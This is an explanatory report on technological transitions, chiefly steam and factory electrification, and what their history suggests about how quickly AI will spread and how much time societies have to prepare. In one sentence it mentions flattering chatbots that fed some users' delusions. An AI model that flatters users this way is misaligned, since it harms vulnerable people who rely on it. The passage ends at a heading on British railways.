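# Technological revolutions as slow transitions, and how the years of preparation are used or wasted

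## What a technological transition and a preparatory period are

A technological transition is an economy's shift from one usual way of producing goods and services to another after a new technology becomes available. Britain's transition to steam power lasted from the late eighteenth century to the late nineteenth. In the United States and other industrial countries, the transitions to electricity and later to computers each took decades. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, AI researchers and governments have disagreed about whether the transition to artificial intelligence will take about as long. Its speed will determine how long people have to prepare.

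People disagree about whether AI has arrived partly because they use "arrived" loosely. One person may say it has, meaning that a model passed an exam, while another denies it, meaning that output per worker has hardly moved, and both can be right.

### General-purpose technologies

Most inventions speed up growth only for a while. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Output per hour grew faster as the bulb spread. Once the market was saturated, growth returned to its old rate, but output per hour remained at a higher level.

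A general-purpose technology adds to growth for much longer. Economists take the definition from a 1995 article by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, which lists three features. The first is wide use across most sectors of the economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that fifteen American manufacturing industries, from printing to rubber, all switched to electric power at about the same time. The second is continuing improvement. In 2007 a $349 graphics processor, the kind of chip that now runs AI models, performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second; in 2024 a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion, according to Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*. The third is follow-on invention, in which sectors using the technology invent things that depend on it. Steam led to the railway, and by 1855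 Britain's railways were worth 30 percent of its annual output, as Crafts (2003) reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*.

These marks reinforce one another. Better engines make new uses worth inventing, and those uses give engine makers a reason to improve the engines further. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* treats this loop as what separates general-purpose technologies from merely useful ones. The boundary is still blurred because, as Jovanovic and Rousseau concede, most technologies have each mark to some degree. By their measures, electricity spread more evenly than information technology, which improved faster and prompted more invention.

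Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, and a 2025 OECD study, *Is generative AI a general purpose technology*, leans the same way. Agrawal and colleagues assume this for their argument but leave open whether AI is a new general-purpose technology, a late stage of the computing that began to spread in the 1950s, one part of data science, or none of these. If it is a late stage of computing, much of the groundwork (networks, digital records, staff who are used to software) is already in place, and a fast spread would not be surprising.

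### From invention to measured gains

Saying that a technology "arrived" combines at least six events. Someone invents it and shows that it works, and someone turns it into a product that customers can buy and use. People first adopt it, then use it intensively, then reorganise their work. Finally, statisticians can measure the gains. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, measured by who uses it and how much.

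The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, firm or sector. In *Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) estimated it for 25 technologies in many countries and found an average of 44 years, ranging from 121 years for steam and motor ships to 7 for the internet. Lags have been shrinking for two centuries, by about four years for each decade later that a technology was invented.

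Intensity of use measures how much of their work people do with a technology, rather than how many people have tried it. Comin and Mestieri illustrate the difference with credit cards, where one can count cardholders or the payments they make by card. The gap between adoption and intensity of use can be large and lasting. A World Intellectual Property Organization study, *How do new technologies diffuse*, puts the adoption lag at 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000, yet developing economies still use technologies only 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

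A heavily used technology pays off only after complementary investment in the new layouts, skills, procedures and laws it needs. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained most once they had redesigned their factories. In research that Agrawal and colleagues describe, American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records cut their costs after several years if they were in cities with many health-software specialists. Hospitals without such specialists nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption.

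The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in his lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology* that each of these stages needs its own kind of evidence. The slides divide the path into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Benchmark tests measure methods, and uplift studies measure products by comparing people working with and without the tool. Surveys can track early adoption, and only economic statistics can show adaptation. An AI model that passes the bar exam has shown a capability, but the result doesn't show how useful the model is to lawyers, whose daily work is not answering exam questions.

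### The S-shaped curve

If one plots the share of possible users who have adopted a technology against time, the line usually climbs slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. The economist Zvi Griliches gave the classic account of this shape using hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began to plant on a large scale in the 1930s. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reduced each region's curve to three numbers: when it began, how steeply it rose and where it stopped. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

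L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here L(t) is the share of users at time t, K is the ceiling, b sets the steepness of the curve and a sets its position in time. Adoption reaches half its ceiling at t = −a/b, when it is also growing fastest in absolute terms. With time in years, adoption takes four years to rise from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling if b is 1, and eight years if b is 0.5. Iowa was among the fastest regions. Farmers in parts of the state were planting a tenth of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. Ceilings also differed, from nearly 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt to between 30 and 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where low and variable yields made the seed unlikely to be profitable on much of the land.

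Two properties of the formula matter for anyone trying to prepare. The yearly growth rate of use is b(1 − L/K), so use grows fastest in percentage terms at the start, when the curve still looks flat on a chart. While L is small, the formula is also very close to K·e^(a + bt), so nobody can tell a high ceiling from an early start. The first few years of data therefore give a fair idea of how fast the technology is spreading, but almost no idea of where the spread will end.

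Some economists attribute the slow start to the way information spreads, mainly from people who already use the technology to people who do not. Others attribute it to differences in cost and profit, which lead those who gain most to adopt first. Griliches found that profit explained most of the differences in adoption between regions. Publicity will speed adoption if people lack information, but it will do little if the cost of changing over is holding them back.

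The S-curve describes the number of adopters better than the amount of use. Almost no Iowa farmer planted only hybrid corn the first time he tried it. When Comin and several co-authors fitted logistic curves to measures that include how intensively a technology is used, the fit was poor in 2,084 of 3,921 technology-country pairs, often because the ceiling kept rising, as it did for cars and personal computers. The share of people who have tried a tool can thus follow a neat S-curve while the amount of work they do with it changes much more slowly and less regularly.

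### Dates for five technologies

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) lines up electricity, the personal computer, the internet and AI by stage, and the table starts from its dates. The row for steam comes from Crafts, and the productivity dates come from Crafts and from Jovanovic and Rousseau.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | A mark of wide use | Measured productivity gains |
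|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | Watt's engine, 1769 | Newcomen's engines, before Watt | Level with water power, 1830 | Mostly after 1850 |
| Electricity (US) | Edison's lamp and first power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | A tenth of factory power, about 1904 | After 1915 |
| Personal computer (US) | Microprocessor, 1971 | First mass-market machines, 1977 | A quarter of workers use a computer, 1984 | Between the 1970s and about 2005, depending on the measure |
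| Internet (US) | No single date | Commercial opening, 1995 | 42 percent of workers use it, 2001 | Counted with computers |
| AI (US) | AlexNet, an image-recognition model, 2012 | GPT-2, a text generator, 2019 | 45 percent of workers use generative AI, 2026 | Too early to date |

Several of these dates are choices that affect the conclusions. Esposito and Zhang both work at the AI company micro1, and their paper argues that statistics will overstate the work AI displaces, so their dates are worth checking. They conclude that the wait between breakthrough and product has shortened from fourteen years for electricity to six for computing and for AI. But if Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, which was operating in 1882, counts as the first usable product, there was hardly any wait for electricity. GPT-2 raises the opposite problem, since few people ever used it at work. Generative AI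 has spread through workplaces at about the pace of the internet if counted from GPT-2's release in 2019, but it reached the same level in roughly half the time if counted from ChatGPT's. Jovanovic and Rousseau start each era when the technology has reached one percent of the typical sector, rather than at a famous event, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology.

The last column is no more certain. Jovanovic and Rousseau thought in 2005 that computers were only then showing up in the figures for output per hour in the whole economy. But Crafts, who added up the contribution of computing and telecoms equipment piece by piece, used estimates of 0.68 percentage points of growth a year for 1974 to 1990, more than steam gave Britain in any period.

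Steam was the slowest of the five. In 1830, when steam supplied as much power as water in Britain, steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock, and as late as 1870 mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power. The engines had to improve before steam could spread further. For the same work, a Newcomen engine burned 30 pounds of coal, Watt's burned 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5. Crafts estimated in 2003 that steam's main effect on productivity came about 80 years after Watt's engine, while electricity's came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. The published version of his paper (2004) places steam's peak effect about a hundred years after Watt.

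### Two meanings of "paradigm shift"

People often call a change on this scale a paradigm shift, a phrase with two meanings. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made it famous with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is what the members of a science take for granted about which questions are worth asking, which methods count, and what a good answer looks like. It shifts when results that do not fit pile up and scientists adopt different assumptions, as astronomers did when they stopped placing the earth at the centre of the heavens.

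In the 1980s the economists Christopher Freeman and Carlota Perez adapted the idea to industry. For them a paradigm is the normal way of organising production, the one a competent manager would choose without much thought, and it shifts when that common sense changes. Scientific and industrial paradigms need not shift together. Watt's engine was in use for some eighty years before physicists had a theory of heat that explained why high pressure saved coal. With AI the scientific shift could come first, and researchers might abandon one method of building models for another while offices carried on as before. From here on, this report uses "paradigm shift" in the economists' sense.

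### Preparatory periods, used and wasted

A preparatory period is the time between when people can foresee a change and when its main effects arrive. Its end is hard to date because effects arrive at different stages of the transition described above. Most effects on jobs and output come late, after work has been reorganised, but a harm that one person can do with one product can occur as soon as that product is available. The same technology can therefore leave decades to prepare for some of its effects and very little time for others.

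A preparatory period was used well if, when the change came, something important was in place that nobody could have built in time afterwards. It was wasted if people could have foreseen the need for such a thing and had the means to build it, but did not. Some periods will be neither, because nothing useful was foreseeable or within reach. Money spent and committees formed are poor guides to whether a period was used well, and so is a happy outcome, which may be luck.

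Hybrid corn is a small example. Seed bred for Iowa did not suit Georgia, so each locality needed its own breeding work. Griliches records that the public experiment stations of Minnesota and Wisconsin started early and did far more than corn's modest place in their states would suggest. Hybrid corn then spread north faster than south. Those stations used their time, since breeding takes years and farmers could not have hurried it once they wanted the seed. Most southeastern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s. They could have foreseen the need, because everyone could see what was happening in Iowa, but it is less clear that they could afford the work. The southern market for seed was poor, though the stations in Texas, Louisiana and Florida contributed earlier than their neighbours. Griliches warns against blaming southern farmers for being slow, and the test supports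 him, because they could not plant seed that nobody had bred.

The main difficulty is judging what was "foreseeable". A fair judgment depends on what people could have known at the time, and hindsight makes almost everything look obvious. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suggest a sensible limit. They argue that people living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial society and planned for it, but that trying to foresee electricity or computers would have been futile.

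There are three competing views of the present transition. Some, including Narayanan and Kapoor, think AI will take decades to change how people work, because firms, laws and habits change slowly however capable the models become. Perez argues that technological revolutions come in surges, each with a speculative first half, a crash, and a second half in which the gains spread widely. Others expect AI to shorten the transition, because it can do part of the research that improves AI, and think the time to prepare is already running out.

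## The view that transitions take decades

The case for a slow transition usually begins with American factories, where electric motors worked well by the late 1880s but did little for productivity until the 1920s. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) made the example famous among economists. Robert Solow had joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David observed that someone in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the generators that supplied electric power. Edison's first power stations were then almost twenty years old, yet only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery.

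### How factories changed over to electricity

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change from the engineering journals of the time. In the early 1880s a single steam engine or water wheel drove most factories. It turned an iron or steel shaft, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts connected this line shaft to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. In large plants, belts also ran to the floors above through holes in the ceilings, and fire could spread through these holes. The shafting turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and friction took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. David explains that because long shafts wasted power, owners had good reason to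 stack several floors near the engine instead of spreading the work out on one level.

The first factory owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with one or a few large motors and left the shafts and belts in place. In textile mills a single motor could drive more than a thousand looms. Devine thinks this looked sensible, since manufacturers knew their shafts and belts well and had to change only "the front end of the system". The switch rarely saved much money in big plants. By 1891 engineers had worked out that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but large steam engines were efficient enough to remain cheaper for large amounts.

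During the 1890s some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. When a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids in 1893, General Electric proposed seventeen motors mounted on the ceiling. It was the most expensive bid, and the owners accepted it. Group drive put less dirt in the air, and General Electric's motors gave off no sparks, which mattered in a room full of lint. Workers could stop one group of machines without stopping the others, and architects could put departments in separate wings that a line shaft could not easily have reached.

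Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 percent. Fuel for power was only about half a percent to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so even at the top of both ranges, the saving was three-quarters of one percent of total cost.

The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Group drive had only loosened the old constraints, because short shafts still hung from the ceiling and machines still had to stand along them. Unit drive let owners remove the shafts, place machines in the order the work passed through them, and use overhead cranes to carry material anywhere on the floor. Roofs and walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and new factories could spread out on a single level because they did not need stacked floors to keep shafts short. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker, summarising manufacturers' reports, said output often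 rose by 20 or 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The manufacturers who reported their results at engineering meetings were probably the ones most pleased with them, so the typical gain may have been smaller, but it would still have been many times larger than the saving on coal.

Unit drive required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine, while a shared motor had to meet only the average demand of its group. This is one reason why most engineers in the 1890s advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines, and why an engineer at General Electric was still defending group drive for some uses in 1926.

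The table sets Devine's figures for the spread of motors beside the productivity of American manufacturing.

| Year | Motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5 percent | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25 percent | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53 percent | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78 percent | 322 | 75 |

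Motors rose from a quarter of factory power to more than half between 1909 and 1919, yet output per hour grew slightly more slowly than in the decade before, and output per unit of capital kept falling. In the 1920s motors spread at about the same pace and output per hour rose by 72 percent. Motors' share of power is therefore a poor guide to when the benefits came. The arrangement of the factory is probably a better one, although nobody collected figures on it. Devine infers that unit drive became usual only after the First World War, based on debates in the technical press, the design of machine tools and the late arrival of cheap electricity from utilities.

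David measured the effect by comparing growth in total factor productivity, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used, in the 1910s and the 1920s. In manufacturing, it grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s, and roughly half of the acceleration was statistically associated with the growth of electric motor capacity in each industry. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of industries. They use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises everywhere, like dough with yeast, and growth that springs up in scattered places, like mushrooms. Growth in the 1920s looks like the first kind, as one would expect if a single technology was changing most of manufacturing at once.

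### Steam was slower, for a different reason

A manufacturer who changed from water to steam could keep the shafts, the belts and the layout. Devine notes that this involved far less redesign than the change to electricity. Steam still took longer, because for more than a century the engines were not good enough for most jobs.

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. In a Roots of Progress (2024) essay on slow technological transitions, Jason Crawford imagines someone who saw it and predicted that engines would soon power factories, ships and carriages. The prediction would have been right except for its timing, since horses were still ploughing fields two hundred years later. Crawford lists what had to improve first. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suits a pump but not a grindstone, and at first the best way to run a factory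 with one was to pump water uphill and let it fall on a water wheel. James Watt and others had to find a way to produce smooth rotary motion. The engine also burned so much fuel that it paid mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. It was far too heavy to move itself until engineers learned to use high-pressure steam. Coal was dirty and awkward to handle, and the oil industry did not offer a liquid alternative until the late nineteenth century. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, and tractors spread only after inventors had developed the internal combustion engine.

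Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850 and 0.38 points from 1850 to 1870. Railways accounted for most of the gain in the 1830s and 1840s, while stationary engines, which drove factories, contributed 0.04 points a year. The price of steam power helps explain the delay. In a Lancashire textile mill, a unit of steam horsepower cost about £20 a year to run in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Watt's engine had been available for sixty years before steam power became steadily cheaper, and for much of that time water remained a reasonable choice for a mill owner.

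### Fifteen technologies in 166 countries

Two famous cases could both be unusual, so Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years. For most countries nobody recorded when each technology was first used, so they inferred the date from the shape of the curve of its use over time. Use of a new technology climbs steeply soon after it arrives and then settles to a steadier pace, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently.

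The method in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, an earlier draft by Comin and Hobijn (2008), produced plausible and precise dates for 836 of the 1,278 pairs of countries and technologies with enough data. The average lag was 47 years but the median was 35, because some very long lags pull the average up. Lags shrank at about the rate that Comin and Mestieri later found, and at nearly the same pace before and after 1950, so digital technology did not start the trend.

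A forecast for AI based on the 45-year average should therefore also account for the trend toward shorter lags. Comin and Hobijn point out that this trend can't continue forever, but it gives no reason to expect a technology of the 2010s or 2020s to take half a century to reach most countries.

A technology's age only partly explains how quickly it spreads. The World Intellectual Property Organization's update, *How do new technologies diffuse*, dates the mobile phone, the personal computer and the modern electric car all to 1973. Phones and computers took an average of 14 years to reach a country, and electric cars took 37. Solar panels, which date from 1954, took 56 years, while fourth-generation mobile networks took 2. Electric cars and solar panels had to compete with existing vehicles and power stations that worked well and cost less. Chatbots reach people through phones and computers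 they already own, so on this evidence AI should arrive quickly almost everywhere. People who expect a slow transition could still be right, because their claim is about how long it takes to reorganise work after the technology has arrived. But the average adoption lag supports their view less than the factory example does.

### Why the delays were long

Steam and electricity spread slowly for several separate reasons, and each kind of delay ends in its own way. How long AI takes to spread depends partly on which of those reasons apply to it.

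One cause of slow transitions is that early versions of a technology work poorly. Steam is the clearest case, but electric motors were also poor at first. Before 1885 they usually delivered less than one horsepower. The alternating-current motor that went on sale in 1892 was simple and cheap, but operators could not vary its speed without hurting its performance. This delay ends when engineers improve the technology, so it should be short for anything that improves as fast as AI has.

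Old equipment that still works causes a different sort of delay. David and Wright argue that progress before the 1920s was slow in large part because it didn't pay to replace serviceable plants built for steam or water power. If factories last forty years and owners replace only those that wear out, one in forty comes up for replacement each year, and after twenty years half still have the old layout, however good the new one is. Real industries were also growing, and David notes that the best electric plants appeared first where demand was rising fast, as in tobacco and transport equipment. Elsewhere the change had to wait for old buildings to wear out, which could take a long time. Devine heard from a former employee of a Maine shoe factory that had run on a motor-driven line shaft until 1962.

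David thought in 1990 that this problem might be worse for computers. A building eventually falls down, and its owner has to decide what to replace it with. A firm's records, codes and procedures also represent past spending, but they never physically wear out, so decay never forces anyone to redesign them.

A technology also needs complementary investment, much of which other people have to make. In 1901 toolmakers generally did not build machines to connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their products, and one engineer complained that only a complete redesign would do. Shops gained less from motors while their tools were designed for belts, and toolmakers had less reason to redesign the tools while most shops still used belts. Factories also needed cheap power. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64 percent of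 their motor capacity themselves, and many small firms could not afford a power plant. By 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. Complementary investment can also make productivity statistics look worse at first, an effect economists call the productivity J-curve.

Educating workers was part of the investment too. David and Wright contrast the United States, where a growing number of young people had finished high school, with Britain, where apprenticeships were in decline and nothing had replaced them. American employers wanted people who could read, count and adapt to repeated changes in routine more than they wanted particular skills. Governments had expanded the high schools before the 1920s for reasons that had little to do with electrification.

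People also had to learn how to use electricity well. According to David, architects and electrical engineers worked out the new kind of factory one site at a time, so they learned only as fast as firms built new plants. Skilled staff often moved between the many small firms in the building trade, so good ideas soon reached competitors. This helped the industry but gave no single firm much reason to pay for the learning. Some suppliers sped up the learning. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free, because a factory that used its motors well would buy more electricity.

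The first adopters of a technology do most of the work of learning how to use it. Britain electrified its factories later than the United States but faster once it started, and by the end of the 1930s it had roughly caught up. David and Wright attribute this to a follower's ability to copy a working system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Japan moved to electric power so early that its steam age was unusually short. If AI follows the same pattern, the first firms to reorganise around it may take many years, while their imitators take far fewer.

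Laws and safety rules can also speed up a transition or slow it down. Legal delays can last for decades, though a legislature can remove one in a single session. In the United States, large regional power networks grew after political changes had freed utilities from most regulation by individual towns. In Britain, Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Safety often favoured the new technology, since factories without belt holes in their floors were less likely to burn down and many paid less for fire insurance.

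### Carrying the argument over to AI

The best-known version of this argument about AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to have effects as large as those of electricity, over a similar number of decades. They argue that different obstacles slow each of the four stages described earlier (methods, products, early adoption and adaptation), so removing one obstacle leaves the others in place.

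Reliability is the main obstacle to turning methods into products. A model that can do a task may not do it correctly every time, which matters most where mistakes are serious. Narayanan uses self-driving cars as an example. A car that handles nearly every trip well makes an impressive demonstration, but developers can't remove the driver until the remaining failures are very rare, and they find rare failures mostly by driving many miles. Hospitals, courts and power companies have similar reasons to adopt models slowly, even ones that do well on tests.

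Users are also slow to adopt new AI capabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nearly a year after the first ones came out, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. Use rose sharply in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the type of model automatically. OpenAI has also sent engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, much as Detroit Edison once sent engineers to factories. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies now accept that building better models isn't enough.

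Adaptation, the last stage, is the hardest to predict because it often requires many people to act together. One example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm from the delay. Each airline, controller and agency would gain from a modern system, but none can install one alone.

Many readers took the essay as a prediction that AI would soon stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor have since called this a misreading. They expect slow effects even if the models improve quickly, so they told people who had adopted their view after a disappointing GPT-5 launch that they had probably misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough should not count against their view. They apply the argument to AI that improves itself too. They think the important limits come from customers, institutions and laws, and an AI system can't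 remove those limits by improving its own design. They also describe the view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". People choose to keep some of the limits, so the transition would be faster if a government dropped its safety rules or an industry stopped waiting for evidence.

The view that transitions take decades makes a testable prediction about deployment, even though neither good models nor bad ones would count against it. If firms began to hand over whole areas of work soon after models became capable of it, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong, and they expect they would be wrong altogether, not just by a few years. They are developing tests intended to warn when AI agents become capable enough for such changes to be possible.

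Part of their case concerns the speed of AI research. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the claim that each advance in AI has to wait until people have widely deployed the one before, because developers need experience from real use. It also reports a counterargument that if an AI became extremely good at programming, it might acquire general skills, such as planning, that helped it in other fields without much feedback from them. Progress in research would then no longer depend on how quickly the rest of the economy caught up. The electrification of factories offers little guidance on this point, because electric motors could not do design work.

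Crawford also guesses, from the history of engines, that the transition will take decades, although he thinks it could eventually bring sustained growth of more than 10 percent a year. In 2024, he saw AI as useful for programming and pictures but weak at planning, remembering and checking facts. Models have since improved greatly at programming and planning, which weakens the comparison with Newcomen's engine. The argument for a slow transition now depends more on old equipment, complementary investment, learning and law.

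The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher until 1993, gives the argument its most confident form in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* on Overcoming Bias, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology. Hanson recalls being told in the late 1990s that the internet had made the old economic rules obsolete, but the economists who said it would take decades to have large effects turned out to be basically right. He counts four booms since 1900 in which enthusiasm for automation rose and fell with the stock market. Three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the current one to end the same way. Hanson quotes Andrew McAfee, who also knows this history but expects generative AI to take effect faster than steam or electricity because it spreads over the internet and anyone can use it by typing ordinary sentences. Hanson answers that making money with AI takes much more than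 that, and that many firms have found it hard.

McAfee and Hanson are partly talking about different stages. McAfee's reasons concern how quickly people can start using AI, while Hanson's concern how quickly they can build a business around it. The evidence from factories suggests that the second stage delayed the gains, since electric motors were not especially difficult to start using in 1910.

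### Time to prepare, and for what

All of these writers conclude that there is time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor base this on the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company trains it. Firms, regulators and users make many decisions between training and deployment, and each is a chance to change the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think governments should pay less attention to how fast the models improve and more to how people use them.

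Narayanan and Kapoor do not think anyone can plan for specific effects. Few people foresaw that chatbots would become companions to so many users, or that flattering ones would feed some users' delusions. The AI-driven manipulation of elections that many had predicted had not materialised when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. They therefore make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks. Resilience is the ability to notice harm early, limit it and recover, which is useful whatever form the harm takes. Hanson likewise recommends policies that don't depend on getting the details right. Hanson would set up insurance in advance that pays out if many people lose their jobs at once and, for the small risk of damage from AI agents that improve themselves, would increase legal liability the closer a case came to that danger. In the meantime, governments should watch economic growth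 and the share of people in work for early signs of a large effect.

These are sensible measures, and most would be worth taking even if the transition turned out to be fast. But slow diffusion is less reassuring for some risks than for others. A hospital has to satisfy its regulators, insurers and staff before it relies on a model, which gives everyone time, but someone using the same model to break into the hospital's computers doesn't have to satisfy any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and say that a reader can accept one without the other. That is a fair reading of the history, since factories electrified slowly because motors were hard to use productively on a large scale.

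### Doubts about the history

Some economic historians doubt that electricity was a general-purpose technology. In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) examined the question using patent citations. Inventors cite the earlier work they build on, so if electricity prompted invention throughout the economy, later patents in many different fields should cite electrical ones. Even economists who like the concept worry that others use it too loosely. David and Wright considered a published list of general-purpose technologies that included the water wheel, the factory system and lasers, and suggested that history may not have been long enough for so many revolutions.

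The argument about delay depends less on the label than it may seem. Factories took some forty years to reorganise around motors, whether or not electrical patents influenced inventors in other fields. The label adds the claim that other technologies with the same features will behave the same way. Without that claim, the factory is one example of a slow change, and anyone arguing that AI will also take decades has to show that it faces the same obstacles.

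It is also unclear how much of the 1920s surge was due to electricity. David estimated that about half of it had other causes, and he and Wright later emphasised one of them, a change in the labour market. More than a million European immigrants a year arrived in the decade before 1914, but war interrupted the flow and legislation then ended it. After 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully, keeping workers for longer and getting more out of each hour. This change was largely independent of electrification, and David and Wright think the decade was extraordinary because the two coincided.

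Electrification seems to have raised productivity in Britain too, although the British economy was in much worse shape than America's in the 1920s. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, and the capital needed for each unit of output fell in every group of industries. But Britain never came near the 5 percent a year that American manufacturing achieved in the 1920s, which suggests that the American surge owed much of its size to wages, schools and management. The forty-year wait therefore looks less like a fixed property of the technology. With a different American immigration policy, the gains might have come at another time or been smaller.

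Computers made up about as much of American business equipment in the late 1980s as electric motors had of factory power around 1900, but David and Wright warned that the resemblance was probably a coincidence. The history showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a productivity surge was bound to follow, or when, because that depended on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made. The same caution applies to using the dynamo to predict when AI will produce a surge.

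Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, accepts electrification as a good example but objects to relying on it so heavily. He would give equal weight to two other episodes. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies, so how people live and work can change greatly without them. The boom that computers eventually produced, in the 1990s and 2000s, faded after only about ten years.

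The productivity boom from computers also took decades to arrive, coming roughly a quarter of a century after the microprocessor appeared in 1971. But a long wait does not guarantee a long period of growth. Electricity eventually brought a decade of exceptional gains in manufacturing, and American productivity kept growing quickly into the 1970s, while computers brought much less. Governments that count on the gains from AI to pay for retraining and support may find that the gains are both late and brief, which is a reason to arrange the money before they come.

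## The view that revolutions come in surges, with a crash in the middle

Carlota Perez, a British-Venezuelan scholar of innovation, explains the long wait for gains by looking at how money is invested. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) she argues that investors rush into a new technology, build too much and lose a great deal, and that most people benefit only after governments have changed their institutions in response. The transitions she describes take about as long as the electrification of factories did, but they have a crisis in the middle, which she thinks gives a society its best chance to shape what follows.

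Perez came to the subject in the mid-1970s, when she joined a research team in Venezuela studying why the price of oil had risen so steeply. As she told Lebdioui (2025), in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, she found that every main technology since the car used oil, electricity or petrochemicals. She concluded that cheap microelectronics would replace cheap oil as the main spur to invention. She added finance to the theory in the late 1990s, while watching the boom in internet shares.

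### How a surge unfolds

Perez defines a technological revolution as a group of related technologies that raises productivity across the economy and brings a new infrastructure, such as canals, railways or the internet, which opens up larger markets. Expertise in one of these technologies also helps with the others, so someone who understands microchips has a head start with software. Perez doesn't count green energy as a revolution, partly because an expert in solar panels has no such head start with wind turbines.

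A surge starts when the markets of the previous surge's industries fill up at roughly the same time, profits fall, and investors look for something new. During the installation period, which lasts two or three decades, financiers pay for experiments and for the new infrastructure. New firms ruin old ones and whole regions lose their work, while governments mostly stay out of the way. Eventually investors care more about rising share prices than about what the companies earn, and a bubble forms and bursts.

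Perez calls the difficult interval after the crash the turning point. If governments use it to restrain finance and spread the gains, a deployment period of similar length begins, in which producers rather than financiers lead investment. She calls its best years a golden age. The table gives the starting events from her book.

| Surge | Start | Crash or slump near the middle | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|
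| Machines, mills and canals | 1771, Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | Canal mania and bust, 1790s | Britain, from the late 1790s |
| Steam and railways | 1829, trials of the locomotive *Rocket* | Railway panic, 1847 | Victorian boom, 1850–73 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh | Slump of the 1890s | Belle Époque, until 1914 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, Ford's Model T | Wall Street crash, 1929 | Post-war boom, 1950–73 |
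| Computing and telecommunications | 1971, Intel's microprocessor | 2000 and 2008, neither sufficient in her view | Not yet |

### The British railways

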